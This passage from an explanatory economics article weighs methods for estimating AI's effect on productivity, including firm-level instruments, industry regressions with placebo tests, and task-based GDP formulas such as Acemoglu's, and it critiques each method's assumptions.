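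These answers don't necessarily contradict the executives. Workers may use the saved time to work more slowly or do tasks that add nothing to sales, and they have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

### American firms as an instrument for European AI use

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both guesswork and selection in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. They combine company accounts with a European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States. The data run from 2019 to 2024, according to the review *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026). Much of that period came before generative AI.

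The instrument for a European firm's AI adoption is the adoption rate among matched American firms, which are in the same sector and size group and have similar investment, innovation, financing and management. If 40 percent of the American firms matched to a Swedish machine maker use AI, the Swedish firm's instrument is 0.4. The idea comes from a 1998 study by Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, which used industry characteristics in one economy as a source of variation in others.

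Adopting AI is estimated to raise a firm's labour productivity by 4 percent, with no loss of jobs in the short run. Wages are also higher in firms that adopt AI. The gains are mainly in medium-sized and large firms, and investment in software, data and training helps firms get more from AI.

The exclusion restriction is that American peers' AI use is related to a European firm's productivity only through that firm's own AI use. In a column reproduced in Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, Aldasoro and colleagues argue that American firms face different regulations and policies, so their adoption is "plausibly independent of EU-specific factors". This is a good answer to the concern that a boom in Poland, for example, drives both AI use and productivity there, but a weaker answer to three other concerns.

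The most serious problem is that the instrument depends on the European firm's own characteristics. A well-managed firm gets well-managed American peers, which use more AI. Bick and colleagues cite British data for 2023 in which 2 percent of firms in the bottom tenth for management used AI, compared with 20 percent in the top tenth. But good management also raises productivity directly. Suppose 45 percent of European firms with high-adopting peers use AI and 20 percent of those with low-adopting peers do. If better management alone makes the first group 1 percent more productive, the instrumental estimate of AI's effect is 1 / 0.25 = 4 percent, even if AI has no effect. Controls for management could reduce this bias, but only as far as they measure management accurately. Aldasoro and colleagues report that European firms and their American matches are nearly identical in observable characteristics,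 but the bias would arise even with perfect matches.

World demand could also affect both America and Europe. If online retail boomed everywhere in 2020, retailers in both places may have bought AI and become more productive. Fixed effects for each sector and each year would not remove the effect of such a boom, though a separate effect for each sector in each year would. American AI use may also affect European firms directly, by giving them cheaper software or stronger competitors.

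The 4 percent may not reflect AI alone, because the survey asks about "big data analytics and AI" together. In the OECD data, firms that analysed big data had a productivity advantage of their own.

Even if the estimate is right, it measures the gain to an adopting firm. Aldasoro and colleagues find it in line with mid-range macroeconomic projections, including Acemoglu's, but those projections cover the whole economy, with firms that never adopt counted too. If adopters produced 40 percent of output, a 4 percent gain at each would raise national output by 1.6 percent, provided none of it came at other firms' expense.

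Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, or more equipment and software per worker. If capital accounts for a third of output, raising output per worker by 4 percent this way takes about 12 percent more capital per worker. One firm can borrow to buy that capital without affecting interest rates, but a whole country has to save more, borrow abroad or invest less in something else.

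### Other sources of variation between firms

Bilgin and Ottaviano (2026), in *AI Unbound*, use the gradual expansion of Turkey's natural gas pipeline network, which improved internet connections, as a source of variation in AI adoption between 2021 and 2024. They find that the resulting adoption raised labour productivity and exports. The timing of pipeline construction may have little to do with any one firm's prospects, but the pipelines could affect productivity and exports without AI adoption, because faster internet also helps firms sell online and a pipeline may bring cheaper energy. Early internet access is a poor instrument in comparisons of countries for the same reason.

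Researchers can also use the work that firms did before ChatGPT. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) sorts firms into five groups by the share of their payroll that went to occupations generative AI can perform, measured before November 2022. It then estimates the gain to firms that adopted because of their higher exposure:

gain per adopter = difference in productivity gains between neighbouring groups / difference in their adoption rates

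If productivity rises by 0.5 percent more in one group than in another and adoption is 10 points higher, the gain per adopter is 5 percent. If adoption is only 2 points higher, the same productivity difference gives a gain of 25 percent, so the paper reports the ratio of the two differences only where adoption clearly rises with exposure. The method assumes that exposure affects productivity only through AI use. The paper calls this a strong assumption because demand for digital services changed after the pandemic and could have affected the most exposed firms.

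*Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, a difference-in-differences study of Irish firms from 2013 to 2024, found that average gains were small, slow to appear and short-lived, though some firms did better. So data from other countries do not simply confirm the 4 percent figure from Aldasoro and colleagues.

### Industries that use more AI

An industry total includes both the firms that gain customers and the domestic rivals that lose them, so industry data remove some of the problem in the two-firm example. Bick and colleagues related annual productivity growth to AI adoption in up to ten broad industries in each of 29 European countries:

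gᵢₖ = βTᵢₖ + αᵢ + λₖ + εᵢₖ

Here gᵢₖ is growth in output per worker in industry k of country i, and Tᵢₖ is the share of its firms that used AI in 2025. The terms αᵢ and λₖ are fixed effects for countries and industries. The regression therefore tests whether, for example, Danish retail grew faster than is usual for Denmark and for retail if it also used more AI than is usual for both.

| Period | Coefficient in the main regression (p-value) | Coefficients without outliers, utilities or both |
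|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 0.025 (0.481) | 0.010 to 0.022 |
| 2019–2024 | 0.100 (0.025) | 0.048 to 0.074 |
| 2022–2024 | 0.259 (0.014) | 0.108 to 0.146 |

A coefficient of 0.1 means that AI adoption 10 percentage points higher is associated with annual growth 1 percentage point higher. Over the two later periods, the estimates imply that 10 points more adoption was associated with roughly 2 to 5 percent more productivity in total. The pattern is similar across American industries. Bick and colleagues stress that none of these results is causal.

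The period before 2019 is a placebo test, because recent AI can't have caused earlier growth. The small coefficient is encouraging, but its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.035, so the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 0.09. The test could have missed an old trend almost as strong as the 2019–2024 result. The estimate for 2022–2024 is harder to attribute to such a trend. But the same placebo test for employment was significant in the main regression, which suggests that some industries with high AI use in 2025 were already expanding before 2019. That result disappeared when Bick and colleagues dropped outliers or utilities.

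Reverse causation is also possible, because the regression relates growth up to 2024 to adoption in 2025. Industries that had done well may have had more money to spend on AI.

The estimates also seem too large for AI to be the only cause. If the share of an industry's firms using AI rises by 10 percentage points and its productivity rises by 2.2 to 5.2 percent, each adopter must have gained 22 to 52 percent, assuming that adopters are of average size and other firms gain nothing. Even if adopters were twice the average size, the gain would be 11 to 26 percent, far above the 4 percent from Aldasoro and colleagues. In the United States, 10 percentage points more AI use among workers was associated with 2.9 percent more productivity between late 2022 and late 2025, or 29 percent per user, but users reported saving only 6.1 percent of their time. Benefits to non-users could explain part of the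 difference, but other advantages of industries that use a lot of AI probably explain much of it.

The industry regression cannot provide a national total either. Its country fixed effects remove any gain that AI brought to all industries in a country, just as year effects remove gains common to all countries.

### From tasks to GDP

Economists can also build a national figure from experiments on single tasks, without comparing economies at all. In 2024, Acemoglu and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did this with the same formula:

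productivity gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

In Acemoglu's calculation, $20 of every $100 of GDP comes from tasks that AI could affect. Firms find AI profitable for 23 percent of these, or $4.60. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of that, or $2.46, and AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost, or $0.66. The economy can use the workers and equipment this frees to produce $0.66 more, which raises total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years.

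Aghion and Bunel get 6.8 percent over the same period, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column changes one of Acemoglu's inputs at a time to Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
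| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | – |

Measured in logarithms, so that the contributions add up, the exposed share accounts for 47 percent of the gap between the two forecasts, the profitable share for 33 percent, the cost saving for 17 percent and the labour share for 3 percent. Experiments on how much faster people work with AI provide evidence only on the cost saving, so even perfect experiments would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. The exposed and profitable shares are judgements about what AI will be able to do and how cheap it will be to use.

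More recent scenarios differ even more. Anton Korinek and co-authors (2026) use similar inputs for the six years to 2030 and estimate a total gain of 0.7 percent in their modest scenario, 3.1 percent in the substantial one and 13.4 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60 percent of cases, and productivity in those cases more than doubles.

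### What the task formula assumes

The formula doesn't require an instrument or parallel trends, and faster AI adoption in fast-growing countries doesn't bias it, but it does assume that experiments represent ordinary work. Bick and colleagues list eight studies with productivity gains averaging 31 percent, ranging from 5 percent for taxi drivers to 96 percent for radiologists. They caution that researchers may choose tasks where AI seems likely to help, and that experiments that find no effect may go unpublished. Someone who produces 31 percent more per hour needs 24 percent less time for the same work (1 − 1/1.31), so the cost saving used in the formula should be 24 percent, not 31.

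Another assumption is that saved time becomes output. If American workers save 2.3 percent of their hours and use all of that time productively, multiplying by Acemoglu's labour share gives a gain of 1.2 percent, almost twice his forecast for a whole decade. If the executives are right that AI has had almost no effect so far, most of the saved time has not yet become output. A St. Louis Fed article, *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, describes a more detailed calculation that combines reported time savings with hours and wages in a model of production.

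The formula also adds up savings on the tasks people do now. It leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could make the true gain much larger, and the cost of reorganising firms, which could delay the gain. It assumes that workers whose tasks disappear find equally productive work.

Finally, multiplying uncertain inputs makes the result more uncertain than any one of them. If the exposed share, the profitable share and the cost saving could each be half or twice Acemoglu's figure, the gain could be anywhere from 0.08 to 5.3 percent. The formula gives a single number without the standard error that a regression provides, and the precision of that number depends on how well its author chose the inputs.
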